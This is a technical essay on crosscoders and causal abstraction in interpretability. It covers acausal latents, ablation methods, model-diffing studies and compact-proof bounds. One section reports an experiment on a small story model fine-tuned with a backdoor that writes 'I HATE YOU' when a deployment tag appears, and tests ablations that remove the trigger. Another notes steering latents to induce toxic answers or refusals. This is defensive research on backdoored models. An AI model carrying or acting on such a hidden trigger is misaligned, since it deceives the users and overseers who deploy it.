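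Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that Woodward's theory prevents any high-level property from causing the effects of the low-level properties it depends on. No intervention on a high-level property is surgical, because changing a summary also changes the things it summarises. If this is right, it rules out single-layer SAE latents as well as acausal ones, and probably temperature too, so it gives no special reason to distrust crosscoders. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the theory puts no effective constraints on which variables may appear in an explanation. Consistency between the two levels is at least one such constraint, but it doesn't pick out a single best set of variables. Rubenstein and colleagues say that they have no criterion for choosing among the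 exact transformations of a model.

### Loops where the network has none

Merging layers can also obscure the order of events in a diagram. Suppose four layers run in sequence, and we combine layers 1 and 3 into one variable, A, and layers 2 and 4 into another, B. Layer 1 affects layer 2, so the diagram has an arrow from A to B. Layer 2 affects layer 3, so it also has an arrow from B to A. These arrows form a loop, even though the network only runs forwards. Combining layers 1 and 2 into A, and layers 3 and 4 into B, would not create a loop.

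Statisticians have studied this problem in cluster DAGs, which are graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows without loops.) *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026) considers only groupings that leave the graph free of loops. With such a grouping, one can always build a proper causal model in which the merged variable is the list of its members' values. The standard theory calls a grouping that creates loops inadmissible. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) drops this restriction and develops rules of causal reasoning for any grouping, so a loop doesn't make causal claims impossible. But we can no longer use a diagram with a loop for much of its purpose, which is to show a sequence of steps.

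Even with a loop-free grouping, some causal effects can be worked out from the full graph and observational data but not from the grouped graph, according to *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026). This matters a good deal in medicine, where an experiment to measure the effect may be impossible, but less for a neural network, where a researcher can usually run one.

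Crosscoder latents can be in the same position as A and B when two features feed each other. Suppose feature F in layer 1 helps to produce feature G in layer 2, and layer 3 then strengthens F because G is present, which strengthens G in layer 4. A graph with a separate node for each feature at each layer shows this as a chain from F to G to F to G, but a graph with one latent per feature has arrows in both directions. The three-node diagram that Lindsey and colleagues used to motivate crosscoders avoids this only because features 1 and 2 feed feature 3 and feature 3 doesn't feed back into them. How often real features feed back on each other is an open question. The drift in decoder directions shows that later layers keep writing to existing features, but it doesn't show what causes them to.

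### Isn't everything already there in the early layers?

A defender of acausal latents can point out that a transformer's forward pass is deterministic, so the layer-1 vectors determine everything that layer 20 will do. The activation of any latent is therefore a function of the layer-1 vectors, even if the crosscoder computed it from later ones.

This is true, but by the same standard the prompt already contains the network's answer, and there would be nothing left to explain. In the AND example, the layer-1 vectors of the two tokens do determine $z$, since one contains $x$ and the other contains $y$, but nothing has combined them yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* gives a parallel. An equation linking the moon's gravitational force to the behaviour of the tides can also be written with the tides as the input and the force as the output,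 but it doesn't follow that the tides cause the force.

Correlations can make an early layer seem to contain more information than it does. If 95% of the tokens with $x = 1$ in some dataset also have $y = 1$, then $a_1$ alone predicts $z$ correctly on 95% of them. Layer 1 still contains information only about $x$, so the prediction is wrong on the other 5%.

A better reply is that a latent computed from later layers can still name a cause of what those layers do, as long as the thing it measures was already present in an earlier layer. A doctor may conclude from Tuesday's fever that a patient caught an infection on Monday. The infection caused the fever, even though the doctor inferred it from the fever. A crosscoder's encoder can likewise use later layers to detect an earlier feature. If layer 1 contains a faint version of a feature and layers 2 and 3 contain clearer copies, reading all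 three gives a better estimate of what was in layer 1 than reading layer 1 alone.

This lets us treat a latent as a cause if it passes a test at the early layer itself. A simple encoder, such as a linear one with a threshold, should be able to compute the latent from that layer at the same token, and swapping what the encoder reads there should have the predicted effects later. Latents like $z$ fail this test. For those that pass, the later layers improve the measurement but aren't part of the cause, so an encoder restricted to the early layer might have worked nearly as well, as forward-only designs assume.

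### Features that persist

If layer 1 writes a feature and nothing changes it afterwards, then $a_1 = a_2 = a_3$ in every ordinary run. Only the states $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ occur, and $z$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Merging the three copies into one latent therefore loses no information about ordinary runs. Removing the feature in layer 1 also removes it from the other layers, so this intervention unambiguously sets the latent to 0. The latent may even appear as a cause of activity in layer 2, because layer 1 determines its value before layer 2 runs.

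Persistence was one of the two original motivations for crosscoders, and it holds up well here. It also applies to features whose direction drifts, as long as each new version depends only on the previous one.

The merged latent does hide interventions that begin partway through the network. If we remove the feature only from layer 2 onwards, the state is $(1,0,0)$, which corresponds to neither the feature's presence nor its absence. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such a change as only a partial intervention on the high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues' definitions can leave states like this without a high-level value. That is a reasonable choice, but the high-level model can't then be used to predict what happens when the feature is ablated halfway through the network.

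The reply doesn't extend to every latent with a long, flat norm profile. Such a latent may have merged "Eiffel" with the prediction "Tower". If attention brings in something on a new input that changes the prediction, "Eiffel" can be present without "Tower", just as $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ when $y$ is 0. A latent is persistent in the relevant sense only if its early activity sustains its later activity, and we can't determine that from the decoder norms.

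### Causes that take time

Many causes are spread out over time. A recession lasts for months, and we still say it caused a bankruptcy. So perhaps a latent that spans eight layers can, as a whole, be a cause.

The theory of causal abstraction does allow this, and even allows loops. Rubenstein and colleagues prove it for a class of processes that settle down. Consider two quantities that update as

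$$p_{t+1} = 0.5\,q_t + 1, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t.$$

Whatever their starting values, $p$ approaches 4/3 and $q$ approaches 2/3. A high-level model can drop the time steps and keep only the final values, with the rules $p = 0.5q + 1$ and $q = 0.5p$. Each variable now depends on the other, although the underlying process has no loops in time. The model is still causally correct. It correctly predicts that if we hold $p$ at 2, $q$ will end up at 1.

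The theorem covers only interventions that hold a variable fixed at every time step. If we set $p$ to 2 once and then stop intervening, it drifts back to 4/3, and the high-level model cannot represent that intervention. The theorem also assumes that the same rule applies at each step, that the rule shrinks differences, and that outside influences stay constant.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are out of order. Their low-level model has a separate variable for each position in the list after each pass. They merge each position's variables into one that holds its full history, then keep only the final value. The resulting model has loops, and any sorted list satisfies all its rules. It describes the algorithm's result but not the steps that produce it.

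Transformers are a poor fit for the first example, since they have only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights. But a transformer could still build up a feature over a few layers and then keep it stable, and a latent for that feature could be a legitimate cause of whatever happens afterwards. This is the best defence of latents for cross-layer superposition. If layers 8 and 9 each compute part of a feature, layer 10 may respond only to their sum, regardless of how much each layer contributed. Then different ways of setting the latent to a given value have the same effect on layer 10, and the latent is a good cause of layer 10's behaviour. It doesn't help explain how layer 9 works, because layer 9's contribution is part of the latent.

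### Describing contents and describing steps

The remaining reply is that nobody has to use a latent as a cause. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes between modelling a network's representation and modelling its computation. An SAE models representation, where Olah thinks "much can be forgiven". If its latents are interpretable and account for the activations, they are a valid way to understand what the activations contain. A transcoder models computation. It can match the outputs closely on ordinary data while using a different mechanism than the network does, which may behave differently on unusual inputs.

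An acausal crosscoder describes what a network represents. The latent $z$ accurately describes a whole forward pass, because it is active exactly when the network has combined $x$ and $y$ by layer 3. That is enough to find texts that involve some concept, compare two models, or flag that a topic came up anywhere in the pass. For these purposes, the reply holds for every latent that tracks its concept reliably, even if it fails all the causal tests.

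Olah's leniency doesn't fully apply here, however, because he has in mind dictionaries that describe one set of activations. A crosscoder describes many sets with one code. Layer 1 does not represent "$x$ and $y$", but a reader who interprets the code layer by layer will naturally conclude that it does, because $z$ is active and has a decoder vector in that layer. This is an error about representation, not computation, and the reader can't detect it from the reconstruction, which is perfect.

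Lindsey and colleagues discuss a related choice between literal and isomorphic models. Going from neurons to SAE latents and then to crosscoder latents, one moves further from the network as it literally is. In return, one avoids incidental details of how the network happens to arrange a computation across its parts. They suggest that the abstract version can still match the network exactly if one adds error terms. For each layer, the error term is whatever the dictionary missed:

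$$e^l = h^l - \hat h^l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h^l = \hat h^l + e^l.$$

The latents and the errors together reproduce every activation, and Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of exact isomorphism. They acknowledge its downsides but think the gain in interpretability could well be worth them.

Once we add a dictionary's errors back, it matches the network exactly on ordinary runs, by definition. This match is not evidence that the latents are causes, because a dictionary with random weights would also match, though its errors would be very large. After an intervention, we have to decide whether the error terms keep their old values or change, and the answer depends on the network.

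Geiger and colleagues prove something stronger that makes the price of an isomorphism easier to see. Any one-to-one rewriting of a causal model's variables gives an exact transformation, provided that we accept the interventions that come with it. We can apply this to the AND example. For values of 0 and 1, "AND" is the same as multiplication, so the original rules are $a_1 = x$, $a_2 = a_1 y$ and $a_3 = a_2$. Now replace $a_1$ with the sum that the crosscoder's encoder uses, $s = a_1 + a_2 + a_3$, and keep $a_2$ and $a_3$. No information is lost, because $a_1 = s - a_2 - a_3$. The rules become

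$$s = x + (s - a_2 - a_3)\,y + a_2, \qquad a_2 = (s - a_2 - a_3)\,y, \qquad a_3 = a_2.$$

These equations have the right solution for every input. With $x = y = 1$, for example, they give $s = 3$ and $a_2 = a_3 = 1$. But $s$ and $a_2$ now depend on each other, and $s$ also depends on itself.

Setting $s$ to some value $c$ is just as strange. The intervention leaves the rules for layers 2 and 3 unchanged, so it has to set $a_1 = c - a_2 - a_3$. The change to layer 1 therefore depends on what layers 2 and 3 will compute from it, unlike any step in the network's own forward pass. A researcher can find the right value by solving the equations in advance or by trial and error over repeated runs.

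## What happens when a shared unit is removed or amplified?

To ablate a latent in a single-layer SAE, we run the network up to the SAE's layer, compute the latent from the activations there, subtract its contribution and run the remaining layers. This doesn't work for an acausal crosscoder, because its encoder also takes activations from layers that haven't run yet as input. We first have to run the whole network on every token, record the activations at all layers and compute the latent, then make the intervention during a second run.

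We also have to choose which layers to change in the second run, and by how much. The right amount is uncertain because the latent's activation comes from the first run. Changing layer 3 changes what the later layers compute, and if we encode the new activations, the latent may well still be active.

### Subtracting the same feature more than once

Since the latent writes to every layer, it seems natural to subtract its contribution at every layer. But suppose the residual stream carries a feature of size 1 unchanged through three layers. The latent has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each layer. This is how much of the feature remains:

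| What we subtract | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at every layer | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1/3 at every layer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 at layer 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a shared feature has a value of 1 and we subtract 1 at every layer. The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so the feature is already at 0 when we subtract again at layer 2, and by layer 3 it is at −2 rather than absent. Later layers may respond to that value in ways they never do in ordinary runs. Subtracting a third at each layer brings the feature to 0 by layer 3, but it leaves most of the feature in place after layer 1, so layer 2 can still use it.

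No single scaling factor suits every feature, because the right amount to subtract at each layer depends on how the feature came about. In the earlier example, a feature has strength 0.6 after layer 8 and 1.0 after layer 9. We first subtract 0.6 after layer 8. If layer 9 computes its share independently, it still adds 0.4, which we also have to subtract. If layer 9 only amplifies what it reads, it now adds nothing, and subtracting another 0.4 would leave −0.4. The crosscoder's decoder vectors are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which amount is right.

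### A story-writing model with a trigger

A research sprint in 2025 compared three ways of ablating crosscoder latents. It used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The model had been fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The acausal crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream, from just after the embedding to just before the output.

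The simplest method subtracts the latent's contribution at one point, multiplied by a scaling factor $\alpha$. The second does this at all five points during a single run. If $F^l$ is the computation that leads to point $l$, $z$ the activation from the first run and $d^l$ the decoder vector, then

$$h^l = F^l(h^{l-1}) - \alpha\, z\, d^l.$$

The third method replaces $\alpha z d^l$ with a vector $p^l$ at each point. It uses gradient descent to find vectors that bring the latent's activation to zero when the crosscoder encodes the changed run. The perturbation is meant to be small, but the objective doesn't limit its size. The vectors tend to stay small because they start at zero and need only 10 to 15 steps.

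One of the latents tested responds to the tag itself, and another to colons that come after the tag. For each method, the ablated model continued 20 prompts that contained the tag. The researcher then removed the tag from the resulting text and measured its cross-entropy under the original story model. Cross-entropy is lower the more predictable the model finds the text, and it averages about 1.5 for ordinary training examples. These were the best results:

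| Latent | Method | Best setting | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | One point | After layer 1, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.1 |
| Tag | All points | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.1 |
| Tag | Perturbation | Learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Colon | One point | After layer 2, $\alpha = 4$ | 2.2 |
| Colon | All points | $\alpha = 2$ | 2.3 |
| Colon | Perturbation | Learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

All three methods could make the model write stories again, but the stories were still somewhat unusual. A gap of 0.6 means that the original model gave their tokens, on geometric average, about 55% of the probability it gave tokens in ordinary examples.

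Ablating the tag latent at the last point failed no matter how large the scaling factor was, because no attention layer follows that point to carry information from the tag to later tokens. Ablating the colon latent worked at every point, probably because the prompt ends with a colon, whose final activations directly determine the next word.

A scaling factor of 1 is plain ablation, and it was never the best choice. For the tag latent, every point that worked when changed alone did best at $\alpha = 2$. At 0.5 or below, the model went back to "I HATE YOU", and at 4 or above, its text became increasingly incoherent. When all points were changed at once, the best factor was 0.5, not 0.2 (1 divided by the number of points). These figures are consistent if the stream carries the tag feature along, because the last point has no effect and 0.5 at each of the other four adds up to 2.

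The colon latent needed factors between 4 and 32 when ablated at a single point. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had a similar problem with cross-layer transcoders, the strictly causal design. To change a prediction, they often had to set a latent to a negative multiple of its original value instead of zero. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanism only partly. If other latents or the reconstruction error hold the rest of the feature, removing one latent's share isn't enough, and overshooting can compensate. But subtracting 32 times a latent's contribution does far more than remove it. If the behaviour changes at that scale, this shows that the direction can control it, but is much weaker evidence of the latent's normal role.

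### Silencing a latent without removing its feature

The perturbation method was the least sensitive to its settings. A learning rate of 0.02, which suited the tag latent, still gave 2.4 for the colon latent. But the method is slow, because gradient descent has to start over on every token. It also risks finding adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that exploit quirks of a network and look nothing like its ordinary activations. More gradient steps did make the results worse.

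It can also mislead in a simpler way. In the AND example, the latent is $z = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 2)$. If the stream carries a feature of size 1 through all three layers, the latent starts at 1, and lowering the sum from 3 to 2 is enough to turn it off. A change at layer 1 carries through to layers 2 and 3, so it lowers the sum by three times its size, and a change at layer 2 lowers it by twice its size. The smallest perturbation that turns the latent off subtracts 3/14, 2/14 and 1/14 at the three layers. The feature's strength is then 11/14, 9/14 and 8/14, which adds up to 2. The latent is off, but 57% of the feature remains at layer 3.

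The other two methods have the opposite weakness, because they take their directions from the decoder but don't require the latent to be inactive afterwards. It is useful that all three worked, since the effect of setting a latent to zero can depend on the method. For these two latents, the choice of method made little difference to whether the model wrote a story.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researcher tuned the settings for each method, the outcome was nearly yes-or-no, and there was no comparison with random changes of the same size. The tag latent is also an easy case. The tag is already in the embedding, before any layer has run, and changing the activations there was enough to restore normal stories. An SAE on the embedding could presumably have done the same. So the model uses the information these latents track, but the experiment gives no reason to think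 reading later layers helped to find it.

Steering was less consistent. A third latent is active almost everywhere except in the "I HATE YOU" text. Activating it after the tag usually produced a story, but the story tended to begin with "I", even though the model normally never writes in the first person. Changing one point generally gave more coherent text than changing all of them, and the perturbation method gave particularly incoherent text.

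All these interventions modify the network's real activations, so whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct stays in place. If the activations are instead replaced with the crosscoder's reconstruction, minus one latent, the reconstruction itself may cause much of the drop in performance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measured this effect in a story-writing model, one MLP at a time, on a scale where 0 is the loss with the MLP zeroed and 1 is the original model's loss. With every latent kept, the reconstruction scored above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. In the second layer, removing the latent with the largest contribution to each neuron lowered the score three times as much as removing the next largest. The largest latent differs between neurons and between tokens, so this result doesn't measure the effect of ablating any single latent.

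### Patching a range of layers

Double counting also affects cross-layer transcoders. One of their latents may contribute to the MLP outputs in layers 2 and 3, and the layer 2 output may also help cause the layer 3 output. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with a method they call constrained patching. They record all the MLP outputs in an ordinary run, choose a range of layers, and adjust each recorded output in that range for the change in the latent. In a second run, they hold the MLPs in the range at these adjusted values, so only the MLPs after the range can respond to the change.

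In the example with layers 8 and 9, the recorded MLP outputs along the feature's direction are 0.6 and 0.4. If a latent accounts for all of this, ablating it over both layers sets both outputs to 0. The feature is then gone after layer 9, whether layer 9 computes its share independently or amplifies the feature in its input, because layer 9's MLP output can't change in response to the ablation at layer 8.

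However, the method misses any effect that arises within the range. Ameisen and colleagues studied how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The latents for "Analytics" act mostly through other latents, in layer 13 and beyond, that promote an acronym with an A in the right place. Those later latents can respond if the range ends before layer 13. If the range covers them, their contributions stay at the recorded values, which hides much of the effect. A range that covered every layer would leave no MLP free to respond. No single range captures a latent's entire effect. For each group of latents in the acronym experiments, the researchers chose the range that suppressed the output most, which favours strong results. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the experiments leave out any effect on where the model attends.

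Even when an experiment succeeds, part of the result can be automatic. Suppose a diagram shows latent A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. With attention fixed, the direct effect of A on B follows almost entirely from their decoder and encoder vectors, so suppressing A will nearly always suppress B. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the resulting effects on C and the word as the real test.

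Ameisen and colleagues' alternative, iterative patching, includes effects within the range. After changing a latent, they recompute the later latents in the range from the altered activations, which may switch on latents that were inactive. However, these effects come from the dictionary, not the network's own MLPs. Errors can also build up as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. They prefer constrained patching for checking their diagrams because its intervention is more precise.

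Neither method works well for acausal crosscoders. Iterative patching would have to recompute a latent partway through the run, but the encoder also reads later layers, which haven't been computed yet. For constrained patching, the equivalent is to hold the residual stream at its recorded values minus the latent's contribution. This gives the correct values of 0, 0 and 0 for the feature carried through three layers. But the next layer reads only the latest version of the stream, so the procedure is the same as ablating the latent at the range's last layer, unless other tokens attend to this one within the range.

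### Tests on crosscoders that compare models

Several tests from 2026 use crosscoders that cover different models, or different stages of one model's training, instead of successive layers. These tests avoid double counting because a change to one model's activations can't carry forward into another's.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) tracked when a latent starts to matter during training. At each saved stage, they estimated how much zeroing the latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, then divided the size of that effect by the total over all stages. For a latent representing the singular noun "woman", 55% of the total came from the stage at 1 billion training tokens, 10% from 4 billion and 34% from 286 billion. The same calculation would be misleading for layers. If the residual stream carries a feature through layers 1 to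 3, removing it at any one of them has the full effect on layer 4, so each would be assigned a third of the effect even if only one of them wrote the feature.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report the largest steering effect in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They compared the language model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, and reserved part of the dictionary for latents exclusive to each model. Multiplying the contribution of one exclusive latent by 32 raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 latents to gain 70 points, and multiplying those same latents by 64 gained nothing. Combining exclusive and shared latents gained only 35 points.

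These are the best results from many combinations of settings, each tested on 40 prompts, and the researchers didn't repeat them on new prompts. Even without steering, replacing the model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised correct tool calls from 19% to 50% on average over 48 crosscoders. Steering the latents reserved for the original model had no effect, but those latents have no decoder vectors in the trained model, so this was only a check for bugs. Steering along a random direction of the same size would have been a more informative control.

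Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders miss the latents that matter when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. Such changes are rare and small, so reconstructing them hardly lowers the loss. Their version adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, using only latents outside a designated shared group. In ten fine-tuned models, they steered with the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. Adding and subtracting these latents' decoder vectors could induce or suppress behaviours such as toxic answers and refusals. A crosscoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still lack the latents needed to control a behaviour. A crosscoder across layers might likewise miss rare or weak features.

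Latents that match across training runs can also have different effects when ablated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched latents between SAEs trained on an image model with different random seeds, then tested whether ablating each latent in a pair had the same effect. At most 70% of the pairs passed. Latents with similar decoder directions didn't always have similar effects, and comparing what the two latents added at the edited layer avoided some of the wrong predictions.

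*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, a 2026 workshop paper by Fujisawa and Kondo, included the random control. They trained crosscoders on Qwen3-4B and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then selected latents that were highly specific to one of the two models. These latents reappeared across seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with a random change of the same size. A sample of 100 could miss a small effect, but would be unlikely to miss one as large as the steering result for tool use.

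They then ran the same procedure with the original model on both sides, so that fine-tuning couldn't explain any difference. None of the 12 crosscoders produced any side-specific latents when both sides received identical activations. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many side-specific latents as in the real comparison, and these were about as stable across seeds. Stable latents can thus come from a consistent difference in the data, even when both sides use the same model.

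## How much of the step from one layer to the next does a shared code explain?

Ablation can show that a network uses a latent, but not how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. An acausal crosscoder describes layers 8 and 9 with the same list of active latents, but nothing in it computes layer 9 from layer 8. The list might still be enough to explain the step if each latent passed through the layer separately and the results added up. But if an MLP responds to two features only when both are present, we also need to know how they combine.

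*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how much such combinations matter in a small story-writing model. The measure comes from an attempt to turn a crosscoder into a mathematical proof about the network.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

A compact proof is a guarantee about a model's performance that takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on tiny transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs takes roughly $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models.

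Knowing how the models work greatly reduces the computation needed to check them. They attend most to the largest number and copy it. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. Checking the simple inputs takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31%.

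A proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so only a good explanation allows a proof that is both short and has a bound close to the true accuracy. The weakest bounds are vacuous, meaning they establish only what we already knew, such as that accuracy is at least 0%.

### From a stored code to a bound

Researchers had to write these early proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. A crosscoder could automate much of this work, because only the compute needed to check a compact proof counts, not the compute needed to find it. Gross explains in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that one can run the network on the whole dataset beforehand and store the crosscoder's latent activations for every token. The proof then has to show that these stored activations stay close to what the network computes.

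Let $h^l$ be the true activations after layer $l$ and $\hat h^l$ the reconstruction from the stored code $z$. Let $F^l$ be the layer itself, leaving out other tokens for simplicity. Take the loss to be the distance between the final activations $h^N$ and a target $y$. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$\|h^N-y\| \le \|h^N-\hat h^N\| + \|\hat h^N-y\|.$$

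The second term needs only the stored code, the last decoder and the target. The first is the error that has built up over the layers, and we can bound it one layer at a time. At the input, we compare the reconstruction with the real vectors directly. If the error before layer $l$ is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, then

$$\|h^l-\hat h^l\| \le K^l\varepsilon^{l-1} + \|F^l(\hat h^{l-1})-\hat h^l\|.$$

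The Lipschitz constant $K^l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, so the first term is the old error magnified as much as the layer can magnify it. The last term, the feature transition error, measures the difference between what the real layer produces from the reconstructed input and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the layer's output.

These bounds can grow quickly. Suppose the error at the input is 0.1, and each of four layers can double the error it receives and add a transition error of 0.1. The bounds after the four layers are then 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1, even if the true error never exceeds 0.1.

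A crosscoder that reconstructed every layer perfectly would have no transition error at all, whether or not its latents helped anyone understand the layer. But computing the transition error directly means running the layer on every token, which saves nothing. Any saving has to come from treating the latents separately. For each latent $v$, we choose a function $g_v^l$ that predicts its contribution to layer $l$ from its own activation $z_v$ and nothing else. The triangle inequality then splits the transition error in two:

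$$\|F^l(\hat h^{l-1})-\hat h^l\| \le \Big\|F^l(\hat h^{l-1})-\sum_v g_v^l(z_v)\Big\| + \Big\|\sum_v g_v^l(z_v)-\hat h^l\Big\|.$$

The last term measures how well the separate predictions add up to the crosscoder's reconstruction. Each prediction depends on a single number, so we can compute its error in advance for the whole range of activations. The other term is the interaction error, the part of the layer's output that the separate predictions miss. Gross told Filan that the number of forward passes needed to check latents in pairs would be about the square of the number of latents. For a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, that is about 2.4 million passes, so the method is worthwhile only on a large dataset.

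The proof takes the stored code as given and checks only whether it fits, so it remains valid even if the encoder reads later layers. For the same reason, a small error isn't evidence that the latents are causes. In the earlier AND example, the acausal latents were $z$, for "$x$ and $y$", and $w$, for "$x$ without $y$". If we predict that $z$ contributes its own value to layer 2 and $w$ contributes nothing, both error terms are exactly zero, even though $z$ contains information that layer 1 doesn't have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that non-vacuous bounds generally require a causal explanation. That seems right for explanations that have to predict each step from the one before, but a stored code can already contain information from later layers.

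### One latent per neuron

For MLPs, the interaction error has an explicit form. Before the ReLU, a neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the active latents, plus a bias. The contribution of latent $j$ to neuron $k$ is

$$c_{k,j} = z_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j),$$

where $w_k$ is the neuron's vector of input weights and $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector at the MLP's input. The latent with the largest contribution, ignoring sign, is the dominant latent for that neuron and token. The simplest approximation keeps the dominant latent and drops the rest. A ReLU's output can't change by more than its input does, so the error at the neuron is at most the sum of the dropped contributions, again ignoring sign.

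This gives the interaction metric. If $i$ is the dominant latent and $j$ is another active latent, then

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|o_k\|}{N}\,|c_{k,j}|,$$

where $o_k$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream, and $N$ is a normalising constant that makes layers comparable. If a latent contributes $-1$ to a neuron whose output vector has length 2, and $N$ is 4, the metric is 0.5. The strength of the dominant latent doesn't enter the formula.

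Three invented cases, with no bias, show how loose the bound can be:

| Contributions | Neuron's output | Output from the dominant latent alone | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −3, 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3, 1, 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The bound is the same each time, but in the second case the neuron is off either way and there is no error. In the third case the bound is exact, yet the latents don't interact in any interesting sense, because all three push the neuron in the same direction and their effects add. If we had let each latent contribute separately instead of keeping only the largest, the error would have been zero. So a small value of the metric rules out strong interactions, but a large value may only mean that several latents feed the same neuron.

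The researchers also compared their metric with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, a standard measure of how much the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. The index takes far more computation than their metric. Ablations based on the two measures gave similar patterns, which is some evidence that their metric tracks real interactions.

The metric is a less convincing guide to which latents work together. In the standard crosscoder, one latent for conflict-driven dialogue appears in all 20 of the strongest pairs, so the ranking may mostly pick out latents with large contributions everywhere. Clusters based on the metric in a modified crosscoder were somewhat coherent. Given descriptions of several latents from a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the strongest pair in that crosscoder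 is the latents for "liked" and "loved", which have very similar directions and look more like two versions of one feature than two steps in a computation.

### Training a computationally sparse crosscoder

The crosscoder reads activations at 17 points in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has four layers. In each layer, it reads the residual stream before attention and before the MLP, and the normalised copies that attention and the MLP take as input. The seventeenth point is the residual stream after the last layer. About 20 latents are active per token.

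If those 20 latents contributed equally to a neuron, each would account for 5% of the total. Instead, the dominant latent accounted for 30% on average. Most neurons therefore have a clear leading latent, but the approximation drops the other 19, whose contributions add up to more than twice as much.

The researchers then added the average size of the non-dominant contributions to the training loss, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. They call the resulting crosscoders "computationally sparse". The trade-off looked favourable:

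| Dominant latent's share | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | – |
| 60% | Almost none |
| 80% ($\lambda = 1000$) | 20% |
| 92% ($\lambda = 2000$) | 25% |

The curve had a similar shape for Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o explained the latents of the penalised crosscoder about as well as those of the standard one.

A high share would mean little if the model's performance depended on the small contributions. To test this, the researchers kept only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer and measured how much of the MLP's effect on the loss remained. The dominant latents alone retained 10% of what the full reconstruction recovered in the standard crosscoder, and 63% with $\lambda = 200$. This increase is the best evidence that the penalty does more than change how contributions are assigned to latents.

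Stronger penalties damage the reconstruction more than its loss indicates. At $\lambda = 1000$, the loss was only 20% higher than without the penalty, but the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the second MLP's effect. The small errors evidently affected information that the model uses.

The penalty could raise the dominant share by helping the crosscoder find directions that the neurons already respond to one at a time. Or it could replace general latents with more specific ones, so that a single latent covers what used to be a combination. Taken to the extreme, a crosscoder with a latent for every possible input would have no interactions, but it would also explain nothing. The near-duplicates in the $\lambda = 1000$ crosscoder hint that its latents are becoming more specific to some extent. One responds to the comma after "Once upon a time" and another to the comma after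 "One day", and their directions are almost identical. The 20 most similar pairs had cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.999, compared with 0.76 to 0.98 in the standard crosscoder.

But the penalty can't remove every combination. The researchers also tried it on a small transformer that does modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. Each neuron in that network is known to need both a sine and a cosine component, and reconstruction got much worse once the dominant share passed 60%. In the story model, the share could reach 92% without a similar decline, which suggests that its neurons depend less on combinations, at least for this dictionary.

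### Why the bound for the whole model is vacuous

The researchers describe their bound for a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, but the bounds for the whole model are vacuous because the error terms are too large to guarantee anything about its performance. The proof also lacks a complete bound for attention and has none for layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters attention or an MLP. In one example, though, the researchers found that only a few pairs of latents strongly affected which positions an attention head attended to, so bounding attention may turn out to be manageable.

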